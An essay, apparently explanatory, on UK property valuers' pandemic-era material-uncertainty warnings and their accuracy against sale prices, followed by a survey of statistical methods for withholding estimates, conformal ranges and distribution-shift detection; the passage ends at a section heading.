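| 14 May 2020 | Primary healthcare buildings; large food stores let to major operators; buildings with at least 20 years of rent due from very secure tenants, such as government |
| 21 May | Long residential ground rents; most housing-association homes |
| 28 May | Smaller food stores; commercial forestry; specialist supported housing |
| 11 June | Industrial buildings and warehouses; professionally managed homes built for rent |
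| 7 July | Central London offices; professionally managed student housing |
| 14 July | Homes in England (Wales on 4 August, Scotland on 12 August, Northern Ireland on 28 August) |
| 4 August | All other offices; most other healthcare property |
| 9 September | Everything else, except some property that valuers assess from its trading potential, such as hotels |
| 11 May 2021 | Hotels and other trading property |

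The order makes sense because surgeries and supermarkets kept their tenants and income through the lockdown, so the pandemic had changed them less. Hotels that the government had closed had no recent trade from which to estimate future earnings, and the forum thought it too early to judge even after most businesses reopened.

The piecemeal approach affected when funds could reopen. In the spring, a fund with 35% of its assets in offices, 35% in warehouses, 25% in shops and 5% in cash would have had 95% of its assets covered by the declaration. After 4 August only the shops were still affected, but they would have kept the fund above the FCA's 20% threshold until 9 September, when the forum lifted the warning for shops.

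The forum never published a minimum number of sales for ending the warning, and the evidence it relied on seems to have varied. In July, the JLL valuer wrote that "direct, observable market transactions" and clearer market sentiment were needed, along with other indicators. In September, RICS acknowledged that sales in many sectors were still very low and pointed to other evidence, such as rent collection, rent reductions agreed with tenants, and the outcomes of rescue deals between struggling companies and their creditors. Valuers can't tell from rent collection what yield buyers want, however. JLL's head of UK valuation was more positive in Estates Gazette's *MUCs lifted for nearly all UK property valuations* (2020), citing "increasing visibility of transactional evidence across all sectors". Both RICS and JLL could be right if sales were recovering from almost nothing.

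Waiting for plenty of sales would have had a drawback too. When RICS ended the general warning for warehouses in June, the valuation firm Cooke & Arkwright predicted that removing it would encourage sales. If so, a declaration of uncertainty can prolong the shortage of sales evidence that justified it. This was one firm's opinion, but it is plausible, because a buyer or lender who reads that a valuation is unusually uncertain has a reason to wait.

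The general warning lasted just under six months, compared with about eight for the clause valuers used after the 2008 financial crisis. Managers had already used the 20% rule in response to the emergency, but by the time the rule took effect on 30 September 2020, the emergency was officially over for most property.

### The second lockdown

On 4 January 2021 the government announced another national lockdown in England, and the rest of the UK had similar restrictions. The forum met the next day and concluded that valuers did not generally need to declare uncertainty again, except for some trading property such as hotels (AREF, 2021).

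The forum argued that declarations are for sharp, unpredicted shocks that temporarily suspend market activity. It also noted that the guidance of the time used the word "unprecedented", which hardly described a second lockdown. More importantly, by January 2021 valuers had seen how buyers and tenants behaved in a pandemic. They could now use sales made since lockdowns began, whereas in March 2020 all their comparables were from before.

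The forum still wanted valuers to caution readers. RICS suggested that ordinary reports include wording about how quickly the market could change in response to the virus, stressing the importance of the valuation date. This caution no longer counted towards the 20% threshold.

### Were the flagged valuations less accurate?

When valuers declare material uncertainty, they imply that a valuation is more likely than usual to be far from the right figure. One way to check is to compare valuations with later sale prices. Kakka and Vargas (2026) did this in *Valuation and Sale Price Comparison Analysis* for MSCI, a company that produces property indexes, using sales from 2000 to 2025 by investors whose portfolios MSCI tracks.

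For each building, they took the last valuation made more than three months before the sale, because a later one might have been influenced by knowledge of the deal. They adjusted it for market movements up to three months before the sale, when buyer and seller had probably agreed the price. Writing $V_i$ for the adjusted valuation of building $i$ and $P_i$ for its sale price, their two main measures come to

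$$\text{absolute gap} = \frac{\sum_i |P_i - V_i|}{\sum_i V_i}, \qquad \text{signed gap} = \frac{\sum_i (P_i - V_i)}{\sum_i V_i}.$$

The absolute gap measures how far valuations were from prices in either direction. In the signed gap, errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a building valued at £20 million sells for £19 million, and another valued at £5 million sells for £6 million. The errors add up to £2 million on £25 million of property, so the absolute gap is 8%. The signed gap is zero because the two buildings together sold for their total valuation.

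The UK results around the two episodes were as follows:

| Year of sale | Absolute gap | Signed gap | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11.4% | +8.7% | 891 |
| 2015 | 9.9% | +5.8% | 1,204 |
| 2016 | 7.5% | +1.9% | 1,094 |
| 2017 | 8.1% | +5.2% | 698 |
| 2018 | 8.5% | +4.5% | 705 |
| 2019 | 7.3% | +0.7% | 876 |
| 2020 | 9.8% | +4.9% | 565 |
| 2021 | 11.9% | +5.2% | 852 |
| 2022 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 743 |
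| 2023 | 8.3% | −2.4% | 584 |
| 2024 | 7.5% | −0.8% | 629 |
| 2025 | 7.0% | +0.8% | 486 |

The typical absolute gap on a building valued at £10 million rose from about £730,000 in 2019 to £980,000 in 2020. But it kept growing after the general warning ended and reached £1.23 million in 2022, the worst UK result in the 26 years. The unweighted average, which counts small buildings as much as large ones, also rose from 2019 to 2022, so a few very large sales do not explain the increase.

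The yearly figures match the warning period even less closely because properties sold months after they were valued. The average gap was 5.1 months in 2020 and 5.6 months in 2021. The 2020 figure therefore mostly covers valuations from about August 2019 to July 2020, and valuers were using the general clause for only the last four of those months. The 2021 figure mostly covers valuations from mid-July 2020 to mid-July 2021, after the forum had begun to lift the warning. Nearly all the valuations behind the 2022 figure came after the warning had ended, even for hotels.

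The 2016 uncertainty clauses look no more accurate as warnings. Buildings valued just after the referendum would typically have sold from late November, so 2017 is a better test than 2016. The gap between valuations and sale prices in 2017 was 8.1%, smaller than in 2014 or 2015. Estates Gazette's account of earlier uncertainty clauses mentions the financial crisis and the referendum but nothing in 2014, when valuations were further from sale prices than in 2020. On these figures, the warnings did not reliably distinguish the less accurate years from the more accurate ones.

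A possible reason is that errors depend more on how fast prices are moving than on how many buildings are selling. MSCI's *Lighter Transaction Evidence May Not Be the Constraint for Valuations* (2026) looked at the same comparison worldwide. The absolute gap had a correlation of 0.46 with the size of the yearly change in values, up or down, but only 0.26 with the number of sales. Unexpectedly, years with more sales had slightly larger gaps. If this is right, the forum relied on the wrong signal when it lifted the warning as sales returned, because prices can move faster than valuers can follow even when there are plenty of sales.

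However, I would not put much weight on two correlations based on at most 26 yearly figures. The market had some sales in every one of those years, so the correlations are little help in judging valuations during a complete halt, the case the uncertainty clause was designed for. MSCI also has a commercial interest in concluding that valuations are dependable, because it builds its indexes from them.

 

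### Good for a fund, poor for a lender

A valuation's usefulness also depends on who uses it. A fund's unit price depends on the total value of its buildings, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. In 2022 the absolute gap was 12.3%, but the signed gap was zero. A fund that owned all 743 buildings would have priced its units almost correctly, while a bank that had lent against one of them could easily have relied on a valuation that was off by more than 10%.

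The signed gap is therefore the better guide for funds. In 2020 buildings sold for 4.9% more than their adjusted valuations. On this evidence, a fund that had stayed open at those valuations would have underpaid the investors who left, whereas most people in March 2020 feared the opposite. The signed gap was larger in 2017 (5.2%) and 2014 (8.7%), and retail funds dealt daily in both years. But owners can refuse low offers and accept high ones, which would raise the signed gap in any year, so it probably overstates how far valuations were too low.

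### Why the comparison is weak evidence

The most obvious limitation is that Kakka and Vargas could include only buildings that sold. UK sales in their data fell by more than a third in 2020, from 876 to 565. The hardest buildings to value, such as closed hotels, may have been the least likely to sell. If an owner turned down an offer 25% below the valuation, the data don't include it. Kakka and Vargas also exclude any sale that differed from the valuation by 50% or more, which removes recording errors but could also remove the worst valuations.

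The adjustment for market movements can also hide an error when the valuer was right to declare uncertainty. Suppose a valuer put a warehouse at £10 million in late March 2020, with a declaration, when buyers would already have paid only £9.2 million. Over the next few months, valuers recognised the fall and MSCI's index for such warehouses dropped by 8%. The warehouse then sold in the autumn for £9.2 million. The adjustment reduces the March valuation to £9.2 million, so the recorded error is zero, although the original figure was £800,000 too high.

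The published figures also combine valuations with and without declarations. Kakka and Vargas mention in a footnote that some valuers added uncertainty disclosures during the pandemic, but do not report those valuations separately. The two groups cannot be separated by year either, because the general warning began in March and ended in stages.

Even with perfect data from 2020, the 565 sales would not be independent tests of the warning, because one shock affected all of them. In March 2020, valuers did not know whether prices would fall by 30% or hardly change. If prices then hardly changed, the valuations would look accurate, but the valuers would still have been right to say that they didn't know. Similarly, values fell by just under 5% in 2016 but could have fallen further. A warning about a wide range of outcomes can be justified even when the outcome is mild, so it takes many shocks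 to learn whether valuers give such warnings at the right times.

### What would settle it

A better test would follow individual valuations. Researchers would need each valuation's date, original figure and property type, whether the valuer declared uncertainty and why, and the price and date of any later sale. They could then compare flagged and unflagged valuations from the same month.

The forum's timetable makes this possible for 2020. The general warning applied to most shops but not to warehouses between 11 June and 9 September, and to homes in Northern Ireland but not in England between 14 July and 28 August. Some types of property are harder to value in any year, so researchers would have to compare each type's errors with its own record before the pandemic. If errors had grown much more for shops than for warehouses, that would suggest the forum had kept the warning where it was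 needed. If they had grown by the same amount, readers would have learned little from the timetable about which figures to doubt.

For buildings that did not sell, researchers could instead collect rejected offers and failed sales, or ask two valuers to assess the same building independently on the same date. A wider gap between their figures than in normal times would be evidence of greater uncertainty, but it would not reveal errors that both valuers shared. Repeating the exercise after several shocks and in several countries would make the findings less dependent on how one crisis turned out.

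During the pandemic, RICS told valuers to note why they had or had not declared uncertainty in each case, so some of the records needed to check the warnings should already exist. Valuation firms could match those notes to later sales.

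## When is it better to give no estimate?

In March 2020, valuers kept supplying figures for the property funds' buildings, but managers suspended dealing in the funds rather than use prices based on those figures. Whether an estimator should give a figure depends on how much harm a wrong one would do compared with having none. Chow showed how to weigh these harms for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

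### Chow's rule

Suppose a lender's software has to answer a yes-or-no question: would this house sell for at least £270,000? A right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and withholding the answer costs $c$. If the likelier answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average. Withholding costs $c$ for certain, so it is cheaper when

$$1-p > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1-c.$$

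If a missing answer does a fifth as much harm as a wrong one, $c$ is 0.2 and the software should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. It answers yes if the house has at least an 80% chance of fetching £270,000, no if the chance is 20% or less, and gives no answer in between. The total harm is the sum of the harm in each case, so choosing the option with the lower expected harm for each house also gives the lowest expected total. If $c$ is 0.5 or more, the software should always answer, because the more likely of two answers is right at least half the time.

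The software needs a probability on the correct side of the threshold, but not an exact one. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, once the chance of a yes is above 80%, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. After a fall in prices, the software would overstate the chance of a yes for almost every house near £270,000. A stricter threshold for yes would help, but only somebody who already knew that prices had fallen would think of setting one.

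### The same rule for a price

A price estimate is almost never exactly right, so the penalty has to depend on the size of the error. The usual choice is squared error, which penalises a £20,000 error four times as heavily as a £10,000 one. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (2020) derived a version of the rule for numerical estimates, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extended it to let the penalty for withholding an estimate differ from case to case.

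Write $h(x)$ for the estimate of a house with description $x$, and $Y$ for its price. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-h(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]-h(x)\big)^2.$$

The first part is the variance, which is the scatter in the prices of houses with the same description. The second is the square of the bias, which is the gap between the estimate and the average price of such houses. The best possible estimate is that average, which has no bias, so Cheng and colleagues' rule is to withhold it when the variance exceeds the cost of withholding, $c(x)$. A real model may be biased, so the test is whether the sum of both parts exceeds $c(x)$.

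For example, suppose a model's usual error is 8% of the price and its user tolerates 12%, meaning a missing estimate would do as much harm as one that was 12% off. Withholding the estimate is then equivalent to a squared error of $0.12^2 = 0.0144$. The expected squared error of answering is lower, at $0.08^2 = 0.0064$, so the model should answer.

Then a shock adds a bias. Nobody knows its direction or exact size, but 10% is a reasonable guess at how large it typically is. If the bias has nothing to do with the ordinary scatter, the squares add:

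$$\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.10^2} = \sqrt{0.0164} \approx 0.128.$$

The true error is now about 12.8%, or roughly £38,400 on the £300,000 terraced house. The user tolerates only £36,000, so the model should give no estimate. But the model's measured error is still 8% because it is based on sales before the shock, so software that correctly applied the rule to that figure would keep giving estimates.

The result depends heavily on the guess that the bias is 10%. The break-even bias is $\sqrt{0.12^2-0.08^2}$, or about 8.9%. Someone who expected a bias of 5%, close to the fall in UK commercial property values after the 2016 referendum, would put the total error at 9.4% and let the model answer. Halving the model's ordinary error to 4% would only reduce the total error after the shock from 12.8% to 10.8%, and most of the remaining error would be bias.

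Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the variance is usually unknown even in ordinary conditions. They use the model's squared errors on past cases to train a second function that decides when to withhold an estimate. This avoids estimating the variance, but the second function, like the model, is trained on data from the old market.

### Who wants the number, and what would replace it

The harm from withholding an estimate depends on the user. A lender who has offered £180,000 against the terraced house is still covered if its price turns out to be £270,000, but a lender who has offered £285,000 is £15,000 short. The first lender can tolerate a much larger error. Squared error is also a poor measure of a lender's losses, because an estimate that is too low might lose the lender a customer, while one that is too high can lose it part of the loan.

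By contrast, an heir who must put the house's value on a tax return by Friday needs a figure. If the software doesn't give one, the heir has to find a valuer in time or guess. If a guess would typically be 20% out, an estimate that is 12.8% out is worth having, provided the heir knows how uncertain it is.

A homeowner who looks up their home's price out of curiosity loses little from a wrong figure, but also loses little from getting no figure. Chow's rule depends on the ratio of these two losses, so dividing both by a hundred doesn't change whether to give an estimate. The owner may also later use the figure to set an asking price.

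Whether to give an estimate depends as much on what would replace it as on who wants it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the replacement in its method for software that chooses between two medical treatments. When the software abstains, its score is the expected result of a random choice between the treatments, plus a small bonus that rewards deferring to an expert or a safe default. Abstaining therefore scores higher only where the treatments' expected results are close. Work on numerical estimates often makes a simpler assumption. For example, *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) assumes that humans handle every rejected case, with the same fixed penalty each time.

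The penalty for giving no estimate can be treated as fixed for an odd house in a normal market, but not during a shock that affects surveyors too. Suppose a surveyor's ordinary error is 5%, and the fee and delay do as much harm as a 7% error. The table compares the model's expected squared error with the surveyor's plus $0.07^2$ for the fee and delay.

| Situation | Model | Surveyor | Cheaper choice |
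|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | Model |
| Shock adds a 10% bias to both | 0.0164 | 0.0174 | Model |
| Shock, but the surveyor's bias is only 5% | 0.0164 | 0.0099 | Surveyor |

A surveyor who has only the same old sales to work from has the same bias as the model, so the shock doesn't change which choice is better. Handing the case over becomes worthwhile only if the surveyor can remove enough of the bias. Even when the model's error is large, withholding its estimate is therefore justified only if the alternative is better by more than it costs.

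### Setting a limit on errors instead

Users often can't put a number on these costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, and ask how anyone would set a cost for the handover. In their method, the user instead chooses the highest acceptable error rate, and the software withholds enough answers to stay below it.

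The method starts with a trained classifier, a score for how confident it is in each answer, and a set of labelled cases that it has not seen. The software ranks these cases by confidence and tries different confidence thresholds. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the cases the classifier would have answered, then calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. It searches for the threshold that lets the classifier answer the most cases while keeping this upper limit below the user's target.

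Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered every case. They then set a target: with 99.9% probability, its true error rate on the cases it answered would be at most 1%. The classifier answered 78.6% of new photographs and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

The guarantee requires the labelled cases and the new ones to come independently from the same source. After a shock, someone would need to reset the threshold using new sales. Suppose the town model's owner counts an estimate as wrong if it misses by more than £30,000, and wants 95% confidence that at most one in ten estimates is wrong. Even if none of the estimates tested is wrong, this takes 29 sales, because $0.9^{28}$ is just above 0.05 and $0.9^{29}$ is just below it.

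Realistic requirements are much higher. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answered cases are needed for an 80% chance of certifying that at most 10% of answers are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, one group needs 179 cases. Certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 cases for each, so a city with 50 neighbourhoods would need 22,500 sales. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases. If a shock makes a model slightly worse, there could easily be too few cases to certify it until long after its users needed it. *SHIFT-JEV* is meant to keep risk within a limit as conditions change, but it also needs batches of labelled cases from the new conditions.

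### Ranges that contain the price nine times in ten

Conformal prediction puts a range around an estimate instead of withholding it. Suppose the owner of the town model has set aside 99 sales that the model did not learn from, and measures the size of the model's error on each one. If the 90th smallest error is £25,000, the range for a new house is the estimate plus or minus £25,000, which is £275,000 to £325,000 for the terraced house.

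To see why this works, add the new house's error to the list, making 100. If the new house is just another case like the rest, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With $n$ sales set aside and a range based on the $k$-th smallest error, and ignoring ties,

$$\Pr(\text{the range contains the price}) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

This calculation works for any model, though a bad model will have wide ranges. But the 90% is an average over all houses. If there are eight terraces for every farmhouse, the ranges could contain the price for 95% of terraces and only 50% of farmhouses, and still contain it for 90% of houses overall.

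The calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A sale after the shock is not exchangeable with the 99 before it, so the terraced house could sell for £260,000, outside its range.

Statisticians can repair the method for some kinds of covariate shift by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. If the town now sells more flats than it used to, errors on old flats count for more. Lawal and colleagues explain that this restores the guarantee only if the old data include some cases of every kind now on sale and the relation between description and price is unchanged. This weighted method returned the infinite ranges in the engineering tests, and it would safely return one for a riverside flat unlike anything in the old data. In the stopped market the weights hardly change, so the method returns its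 usual range, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### Correcting the range as prices come in

A system that learns the true price after each estimate can adjust its ranges as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing one number, the share of prices that the next range aims to miss. Write $\alpha$ for the share of misses the user wants in the long run, $\alpha_t$ for the share the software aims for at step $t$, and $\gamma$ for the size of each correction. Then

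$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last range missed the price and 0 if it did not. In their experiments Gibbs and Candès used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$. With these settings, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows it. After 20 misses in a row, the software would aim to contain 99% of prices instead of 90%. After 23, $\alpha_t$ would fall below zero and the range would become infinite, so the software would in effect be withholding its estimates.

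The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. After $T$ outcomes, the actual share of misses is within

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

of the target. With the settings above this comes to $181/T$. To be sure of being within five percentage points of the target, the software would need 3,620 outcomes, which would take 15 years in a town with 20 sales a month. Corrections ten times as large would cut this to 380 sales, or 19 months, but the ranges would fluctuate more. These are worst cases and the method usually does better. Even so, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary conformal one because it concerns only the average over the whole stream. A system could meet it while missing nearly every price in the month after a shock.

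Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily share-price volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, ranges with a fixed target failed for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to the intended 90%. The shock to this housing-related business was severe, but its shares kept trading, so the software got a new outcome every working day. In a town without sales, there is no $\mathrm{err}_t$, and the range stays as it was before the shock. If a programmer mistakenly recorded "no miss" on days without sales, the range would narrow each day.

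Researchers have adapted the method for outcomes that arrive late. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows an outcome to take up to $D$ rounds to arrive, but this makes the error terms $D$ times as large. A method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles delays of up to $n$ rounds by running $n$ copies of the algorithm in turn. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes a practical problem with late outcomes. The software can issue several predictions before it receives outcomes that show the effect of a correction, so it may correct too far. A lender might issue 50 ranges that are too narrow before the first sale reveals the problem, and then widen later ones too much as the 50 misses come in.

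These extensions suit the ordinary delay between a valuation and a completed sale, but not a market that has stopped for an unknown time, because $D$ is then unknown. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) separates outcomes that are late but certain to arrive from those that may never arrive, and a frozen market has both. Some houses will sell next year, while others will never sell because their owners have given up on selling.

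### Refusing one house or the whole market

Two other approaches use the descriptions of new cases but not their outcomes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) named the first, PQ learning, after the old distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$. The learner receives old cases with their right answers and new cases without them. It produces a classifier and a rule for choosing which cases to answer. With high probability, the rule must withhold answers for very few cases of the old kind, and the classifier must wrongly answer only a small share of the new cases.

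Their algorithm looks for classifiers that give the same answers on the old data but different answers on the new data. Suppose a model has to predict whether a home is worth more than £250,000. One simple rule puts every home above 90 square metres in that group, and another does the same but excludes flats. If the old data contain no large flats, both rules fit equally well, but they give different answers for the new riverside flats. The old data can't show which rule is right, so the algorithm withholds its answers for those flats. It then repeats the search on the remaining cases until it finds no large enough disagreement.

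The algorithm has no fixed limit on how many estimates it may withhold, and should not have one, since every new case might be of an unfamiliar kind. The limit depends on how much the new mix of cases differs from the old. If three in ten homes are now riverside flats and the other seven are as before, the algorithm withholds estimates for at most slightly more than 30% of homes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about a hundred times as many examples as ordinary learning to reduce the error to 1%.

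Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where it would refuse some groups of people more often than others. Their example is commercial systems that guess gender from photographs and are much less accurate for people with darker skin. Refusing to classify those people would reduce the errors but give them a worse service, so the researchers recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning at all. The same concern applies to a lender whose software withholds estimates mostly in a few poor neighbourhoods.

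*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) introduced the second approach, TDS learning, to make the computation easier. A TDS learner either rejects the new population as a whole or accepts it and supplies a classifier. The classifier must have a low error rate on the new cases, and the learner must accept if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. Both requirements allow a small chance of failure.

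One of their algorithms compares summary statistics of the old and new inputs. For houses, these could include the average floor area, how much it varies, and how strongly it correlates with the number of bedrooms. The algorithm rejects the new population if any of these differs too much. If a third of the new homes are riverside flats, a TDS learner may reject the whole town, including terraces that the model could still value. The RICS forum's approach was between the two when it lifted its warning one type of property at a time.

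Researchers already knew how to turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient TDS learner can also be turned into an efficient PQ learner, if the TDS learner works for every distribution.

The construction first runs the TDS learner on the whole population. If the TDS learner accepts, the new learner answers every case. If it rejects, it has found a difference between the old and new cases, which the construction uses to split the cases into regions. In some regions the TDS learner accepts, so its classifier can answer. In others nearly all the cases are new, and the new learner gives no answer. The remaining regions contain so few new cases that wrong answers there do little harm. In the housing example, the TDS learner would reject the town as a whole,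 but the new learner would still give estimates for the terraces while withholding them for the riverside flats.

The equivalence also means that deciding about the whole population is no easier than PQ learning, which was already thought to be computationally infeasible for some very simple kinds of classifier if the data can have any distribution. In the 2023 paper, Klivans and colleagues found efficient algorithms by assuming that the old inputs followed a convenient pattern, such as a bell curve, and the new proof shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary. An alternative is to let the learner request the right answers to cases of its choice before it sees the new population. A valuation model could send such cases to a valuer, but the answers would be the valuer's opinions rather than actual sale prices.

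### If the same house now has a different price

Both PQ and TDS learning normally assume that one rule gives the right answers for old and new cases. Goldwasser and colleagues state this assumption and give an example where it would fail. If software detects illegal images, a change in the law would change the right answers. Their guarantee doesn't cover this problem, which they describe as important but "not addressed here".

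The definitions require the software to give an estimate for the terraced house in the stopped market, which is worse than leaving the problem out. A TDS learner must accept if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, and a PQ learner must then withhold answers in very few cases. A fall in every price doesn't change the inputs, so both learners have to treat the stopped market like a normal month.

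Klivans and colleagues' 2023 paper does cover cases where the right answers change. The guarantee then depends on $\lambda$, the lowest combined error rate that any single classifier of the chosen type could achieve on the old and new data. Suppose a model has to say whether each house is worth at least £280,000, and 30% of houses were worth between £280,000 and £320,000 before prices fell. The right answer for those houses has changed from yes to no. Any fixed answer for one of them is wrong either before or after the fall, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.3. The researchers prove that no TDS learner can guarantee an error rate lower than some constant multiple of $\lambda$. Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without the new right answers, so while sales are stopped a user can't tell whether the guarantee allows an error rate of 1% or 30%.

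A similar limit appears in work on software that takes a series of actions. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extend PQ learning to a system that imitates an expert and has to stop when its training no longer shows what the expert would do. For example, a car that learned to drive on dry roads pulls over in a blizzard. If the expert behaves differently in the new conditions, their guarantee gets weaker as the difference grows, so the user again needs to know the size of the change.

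Other recent theory concerns cases that arrive one at a time. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a stream of ordinary cases into which an adversary can insert any number of strange ones. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for withholding an answer on an ordinary case, but not on a strange one. It is never told which cases were strange. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, later found the best possible trade-off between mistakes and wrongly withheld answers when the adversary chooses the strange cases in advance. For the simplest kinds of classifier, and ignoring constants, a learner that sees 10,000 cases can keep to about 100 mistakes and about 100 wrongly withheld answers. Reducing the mistakes to about 10 raises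 the wrongly withheld answers to about 1,000.

This is useful evidence that even an ideal algorithm can't be cautious without some loss. But the theory ignores the harm of withholding an estimate on a strange case. The owner of a converted chapel needs a valuation as much as anyone else, which is why Chow's rule penalizes every refusal. Both papers also assume that one fixed rule gives the right answer for every case, including the strange ones, so the adversary can send the model a chapel but can't change what a terraced house is worth.

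Applied research has a similar gap. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), most work on selective prediction under shift studies changes in the inputs. That focus is understandable, because researchers can measure such changes without waiting for outcomes, but it leaves out the shock that worries valuers most.

A guarantee is still possible if the size of the change has a known limit. Suppose a valuer is confident that similar houses have all lost the same amount, between £0 and £60,000. Lowering the bottom of the conformal range by £60,000 gives £215,000 to £325,000, which contains the new price at least 90% of the time if the valuer is right. Gibbs and Candès describe an earlier, more general method whose ranges remain valid as long as the new distribution is within a stated distance of the old one, but they note that it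 has no new data from which to estimate that distance. The valuer also has no new sales to check the £60,000 limit against, and if prices have fallen by £80,000, the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

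## Can a model tell that its training data no longer apply?

A valuer who suspects that prices have fallen has usually read the news, spoken to agents or heard of a buyer pulling out, but the town's valuation model has only the house descriptions it receives and its own calculations about them. Researchers have built many detectors that use these descriptions and calculations to judge whether new cases differ from the training data, a task they call out-of-distribution detection. Most work in one of four ways.

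### What the detectors measure

The simplest detector uses the model's confidence. If a model sorts homes into price bands, it gives each band a probability, and the detector raises an alarm when the highest one is too low. If the model estimates a price instead, the detector can use the predicted spread around that estimate. This method catches cases near the border between two categories, but it can miss an unfamiliar case that lies well inside one, such as a riverside flat so large that the model gives the top band a very high probability.

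Other detectors measure how far a new case is from the training data. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how the inputs vary together. With $\mu$ for the average of the old inputs and $\Sigma$ for the table of their variances and covariances,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Suppose floor area and number of bedrooms had a correlation of 0.8 in the old sales. A house that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of only 1.6 from the average home, because large homes usually have many bedrooms. A flat that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in floor area and 1.5 below in bedrooms has a distance of 4.7, although neither value is unusual alone. Density methods instead estimate how common such a home was in the old data. Both distance and density methods detect covariate shift, provided that the new homes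 differ in at least one of the model's inputs.

A third method is to train several models on the same sales from different random starting points and compare their estimates. Five models might value a terraced house at between £297,000 and £303,000, because thousands of sales constrain their estimates. For the first riverside flat, the estimates might range from £310,000 to £420,000. A wide range therefore shows that the old data don't determine the value, but the method misses such cases if all five models happen to extrapolate in the same way.

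The fourth method compares a batch of new cases with a batch of old ones. The software calculates a difference between them, such as the gap in average floor area. It then pools the two batches, reshuffles them many times and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large. If that is rare, the mix has probably changed. A batch test can detect shifts that can't be seen in any single listing. If flats go from one listing in ten to three in ten, each flat still resembles some in the old batch, but a batch of 200 listings is clearly different. The test doesn't show whether any of the estimates are wrong.

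### An alarm for the flat and none for the terrace

All four methods use only the inputs, so they can't detect a fall in prices that doesn't change the inputs. Suppose every house in the town loses £40,000 overnight. The table shows what three of the methods would calculate for the £300,000 terraced house before and after the fall, and for a riverside flat before it. It assumes that the model's usual error is 8% of the price and follows a bell curve.

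| | Terrace, before | Terrace, after | Riverside flat, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | £300,000 | £300,000 | £350,000 |
| Its probability of fetching £270,000 | 89% | 89% | over 99% |
| Distance from the old data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Range of five models' estimates | £297,000–£303,000 | £297,000–£303,000 | £310,000–£420,000 |
| Actual sale price | £300,000 | £260,000 | £345,000 |

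The terrace's true chance of fetching £270,000 has dropped from 89% to about 34%, but every figure available to the detectors is unchanged. The flat sets off two of the three detectors, although its estimate was only £5,000 out. A batch test that gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months has the same 5% chance of raising an alarm in the month after prices fell, because the descriptions of the houses come from the same distribution. A larger ensemble or a better measure of distance wouldn't help, since neither adds the missing prices.

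Real shocks often change the inputs as well. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, examined eight prediction tasks on business records. It classified four as mainly covariate shift and four as a mixture of covariate and concept shift. A batch test would have flagged all eight, since at least half of the input variables had changed in each. But the size of the change was a poor predictor of its effect on accuracy. In two of the tasks, 86% of the input variables had changed, by the same average amount. Accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points in one and rose by 13.1 in the other. Accuracy can rise when the new cases happen to fall mostly into the most common categories.

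### Two accuracies from the same data

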